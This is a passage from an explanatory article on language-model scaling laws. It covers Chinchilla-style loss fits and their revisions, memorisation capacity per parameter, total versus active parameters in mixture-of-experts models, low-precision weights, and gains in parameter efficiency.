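Companies that train language models still plan around the full parameter count, however small a model's λ may be. This is reasonable because, among models with the same design and training recipe, the count closely predicts the loss on new text, and larger models have lower losses.

### Loss as a function of size and data

Researchers in this area write N for the parameter count and D for the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that the loss falls as a power law in N, in D and in the amount of computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Width and depth hardly mattered over a wide range. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and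 proposed the formula that is still the usual starting point:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is that added by finite data.

The constants fitted in 2020 and 2022 are now of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of Hoffmann's results from a published scatter plot by converting the colour of each point back into a loss. They left out five outliers and obtained

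L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

in nats per token. The table applies this formula to four models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Cost of finite model | Cost of finite data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.182 | 0.075 | 2.074 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.182 | 0.032 | 2.031 |

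Trained on the same data, a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss 0.100 nats lower, so it typically gives the correct token about 10% more probability.

The last three models took the same amount of computation to train. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, and calculating how to adjust it takes about four more operations. With a fixed computing budget, a model with more parameters must therefore be trained on less data. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their prediction that an earlier model, Gopher, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher.

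### What later fits changed

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and data equally. They disagreed partly because they counted parameters differently. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters in small models than in large ones. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that Pearce and Song found that including the embeddings raised the fitted exponent for N from 0.135 to 0.366.

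An error that multiplies every count by the same factor does much less harm, because the constant A absorbs it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the 2022 parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, yet every version gave an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The formula published in 2022 had implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to an optimizer that stopped too early, and their corrected constants give about 20.

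The formula itself has also changed. It assumes that the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data, and Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed that it does. They raise the sum of the two costs to a power:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

On the paper's own training runs, k was about 0.31, and the average error in predicting the largest runs fell from 5.17% with the old formula to 0.70% with the new one. On the 2022 measurements, k was closer to 1, the value that gives the old formula, and the two formulas did about equally well.

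A formula that fits existing runs well can still make poor predictions for much larger models. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard fitting method. They then extrapolated to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

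### The missing charge for parameters

In linear regression, each parameter adds σ²/n to the error, but in the scaling law, the only term containing the parameter count N shrinks as N grows.

For a regular model, training on finite data would raise the expected loss by d/(2n), which here is N/(2D) nats per token. That is 0.0025 for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and 0.4 for the 280-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion, although the classical formula is unreliable with so little data per parameter. The fitted increases are 0.075 and 0.125, so the classical estimate is far too low for the smaller model and too high for the larger one.

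The newer law again includes a penalty for size, though a weak one. When k is below 1, a shortage of data raises a large model's loss more than a small one's. But this never outweighs the benefit of size, so the predicted loss still falls whenever N rises.

Besiroglu and colleagues left out five outlier runs, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar computation, and the researchers could not explain why. This is a reason for caution in applying the law, which describes models with plenty of data and gives little information about models with more parameters than training tokens.

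### How much a parameter can store

The parameter count also limits how much a model can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small GPT-2-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The trained model's predictions can be used to compress the strings, and the number of bits saved is how much the model has memorised.

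As the training set grew, the amount the models memorised rose and then levelled off. For models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, the maximum was about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. These figures are lower limits, since training may not find the weights that store the most.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can recall. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models on short biographies written in varied wording. Together with the choice of pronoun, those details come to about 48 bits per person. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and designs. At that rate, a model with 100 million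 parameters can learn about four million people.

With only 100 exposures per fact, the figure fell to 1 bit. Adding seven tokens of useless text for every useful token cut it by a further factor of 20, but marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to a factor of two.

The limit therefore grows in proportion to the parameter count, but the number of bits per parameter depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data measurement with another family of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found 0.78 bits per parameter.

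These limits help explain why parameter count behaves differently in language models than in image classification. If the 3.6 bits per parameter measured in small models holds at Chinchilla's size, its 70 billion parameters could store about 250 billion bits. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens contain about 4 trillion bits, even when compressed with a model as good as Chinchilla. On that estimate, Chinchilla could memorise only about 6% of its training data, so it isn't overparametrized despite its size. Morris and colleagues found a peak in test loss when they trained small models on amounts of text close to the models' storage limit, much like the peak in regression when the number of parameters equals the number of examples.

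Recent models are also far from that peak. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI trained its 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash model on 32 trillion tokens, or 113 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer, because a smaller model needs less computation to produce each token.

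### Total and active parameters

So far the parameter count has measured both storage and computation, but a mixture-of-experts model stores many more parameters than it uses for each token. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

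The table compares this model with others from 2026. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash come from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and those for the K2-Horizon family from *K2-Horizon* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, writing | 748 billion | 16 billion | 47 |
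| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reading | 748 billion | 8 billion | 94 |
| K2-Horizon, largest | 375 billion | 23 billion | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 |
| K2-Horizon, largest without experts | 32 billion | 32 billion | 1 |

Even the total parameter count depends on what is included. DeepSeek's headline figure for V4.1-Flash is 552 billion, which leaves out 196 billion entries in a lookup memory called Engram. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes an audit of the files that counted 748.5 billion. An earlier count of 754.6 billion had included scaling factors that belong to the storage format, and two optional components would add another 14.7 billion.

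The amount of knowledge a mixture-of-experts model can store depends mainly on its total parameter count, even though only the active parameters determine the computation per token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters per token, yet ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found the same tendency in published mixture-of-experts models. Total parameters explained 67% of the variation in how many factual questions the models answered correctly, compared with 41% for active parameters.

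Loss depends on both the total and the active parameter counts. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) fits the loss with a power law in which doubling the total lowers it by about 3.5%, but the total alone isn't enough to identify the best design. Using more experts per token also lowers the loss when the total is fixed. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that when computation is fixed instead, the best models have more total parameters and fewer active ones, and the loss falls as the active share shrinks.

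Theorists haven't settled whether classical generalization bounds should use a mixture-of-experts model's total or active parameter count. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a bound with one term that grows with the ratio of active parameters to examples and another, for the choice of experts, that grows only logarithmically with the number of experts. But experts that are inactive for one token store facts that the model needs for another, so the active count greatly underestimates how much a model can memorise.

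### Weights with fewer bits

The parameter count also doesn't reflect how precisely a model stores each parameter. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Qwen3.6-27B at 51.8 GiB with 16-bit weights and 28.8 GiB with 8-bit weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes with 16-bit weights and 1.4 terabytes with 4-bit weights.

Much of the numerical precision in a language model's weights stores no information. When Morris and colleagues trained with 32 bits per weight instead of 16, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits without losing any facts, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

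Networks can adapt to coarse weights if they have them during training. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) describes this by replacing N in the scaling law with an effective parameter count,

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where P is the number of bits per weight and γ is a fitted constant. If γ were 2, for example, a model with 8-bit weights would perform like one with 98% of its parameters at full precision. With 4-bit weights the figure would be 86%, and with 2-bit weights 63%. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula. *QuEST* (2025) fits a separate multiplier for each precision, and its training method works even with 1-bit weights, although about 4 bits gave the best trade-off.

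The numeric format matters as well as the number of bits. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that rounding errors of a fixed size, typical of integer formats, reduce both the effective model size and the effective amount of data. Errors proportional to the value, typical of floating-point formats, reduce only the effective amount of data.

### Better models of the same size

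Performance at a fixed parameter count has improved quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's effective size as the number of parameters that a reference family would need to match its performance, and its density as effective size divided by actual parameter count. On five common benchmarks, the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall by a factor of about 12 in a year. The rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference family.

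Li argues that this holds for skills such as reasoning but not for isolated facts, which a model can't work out and has to store. Li tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did not score detectably better than older ones of the same size.

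The choice of questions probably strengthens the link with size, because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. The fit's 90% interval for a model's size is also wide, extending about threefold in each direction.

DeepSeek's models partly support Li. V4-Flash does worse than the larger V4-Pro on knowledge tests, which *DeepSeek-V4* attributes to its smaller size, but nearly catches up on reasoning when it can work longer on each problem. The newer V4.1-Flash is harder to reconcile with Li. Before the final stages of training, it roughly matched V4-Pro on world knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The share is 47% if Engram, which is meant to act as memory, is included. Both figures are within Li's margin, and general knowledge tests contain fewer obscure facts than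 Li's questions.

Further training can also improve a model without adding parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more reinforcement learning and some changes to its attention layers, and it still has 2.8 trillion parameters. On Agent Arena, which scores models by how real users' tasks turn out, K3 had a 0.9% advantage over the average model and K3.1 Pro has a 5.1% advantage, IT之家 reports. An October version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with about a quarter of the parameters, scored slightly higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, at 77.0 to 75.5. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests longer tasks at a computer's command line, the DeepSeek model scored 42.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7.

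### Forecasting a family, describing a model

A scaling law forecasts the loss of the next model in a family if developers keep the same recipe and tune it well. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) defines L(N, D) as the lowest loss found by trying many training settings at each size. The law does not predict the loss for poorly chosen settings, as *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) points out. Its constants also change with the data and design. When Videau and colleagues fitted the original form of the law, they got an exponent for N of 0.27 on one set of runs and 0.34 on another.

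Measuring the complexity of what one model has learned is a different problem, because the parameter count is fixed before training starts. K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model, has 70 published checkpoints from successive stages of training, all with the same parameter count. In the Pythia models, the estimated λ rose during training while the parameter count stayed the same.
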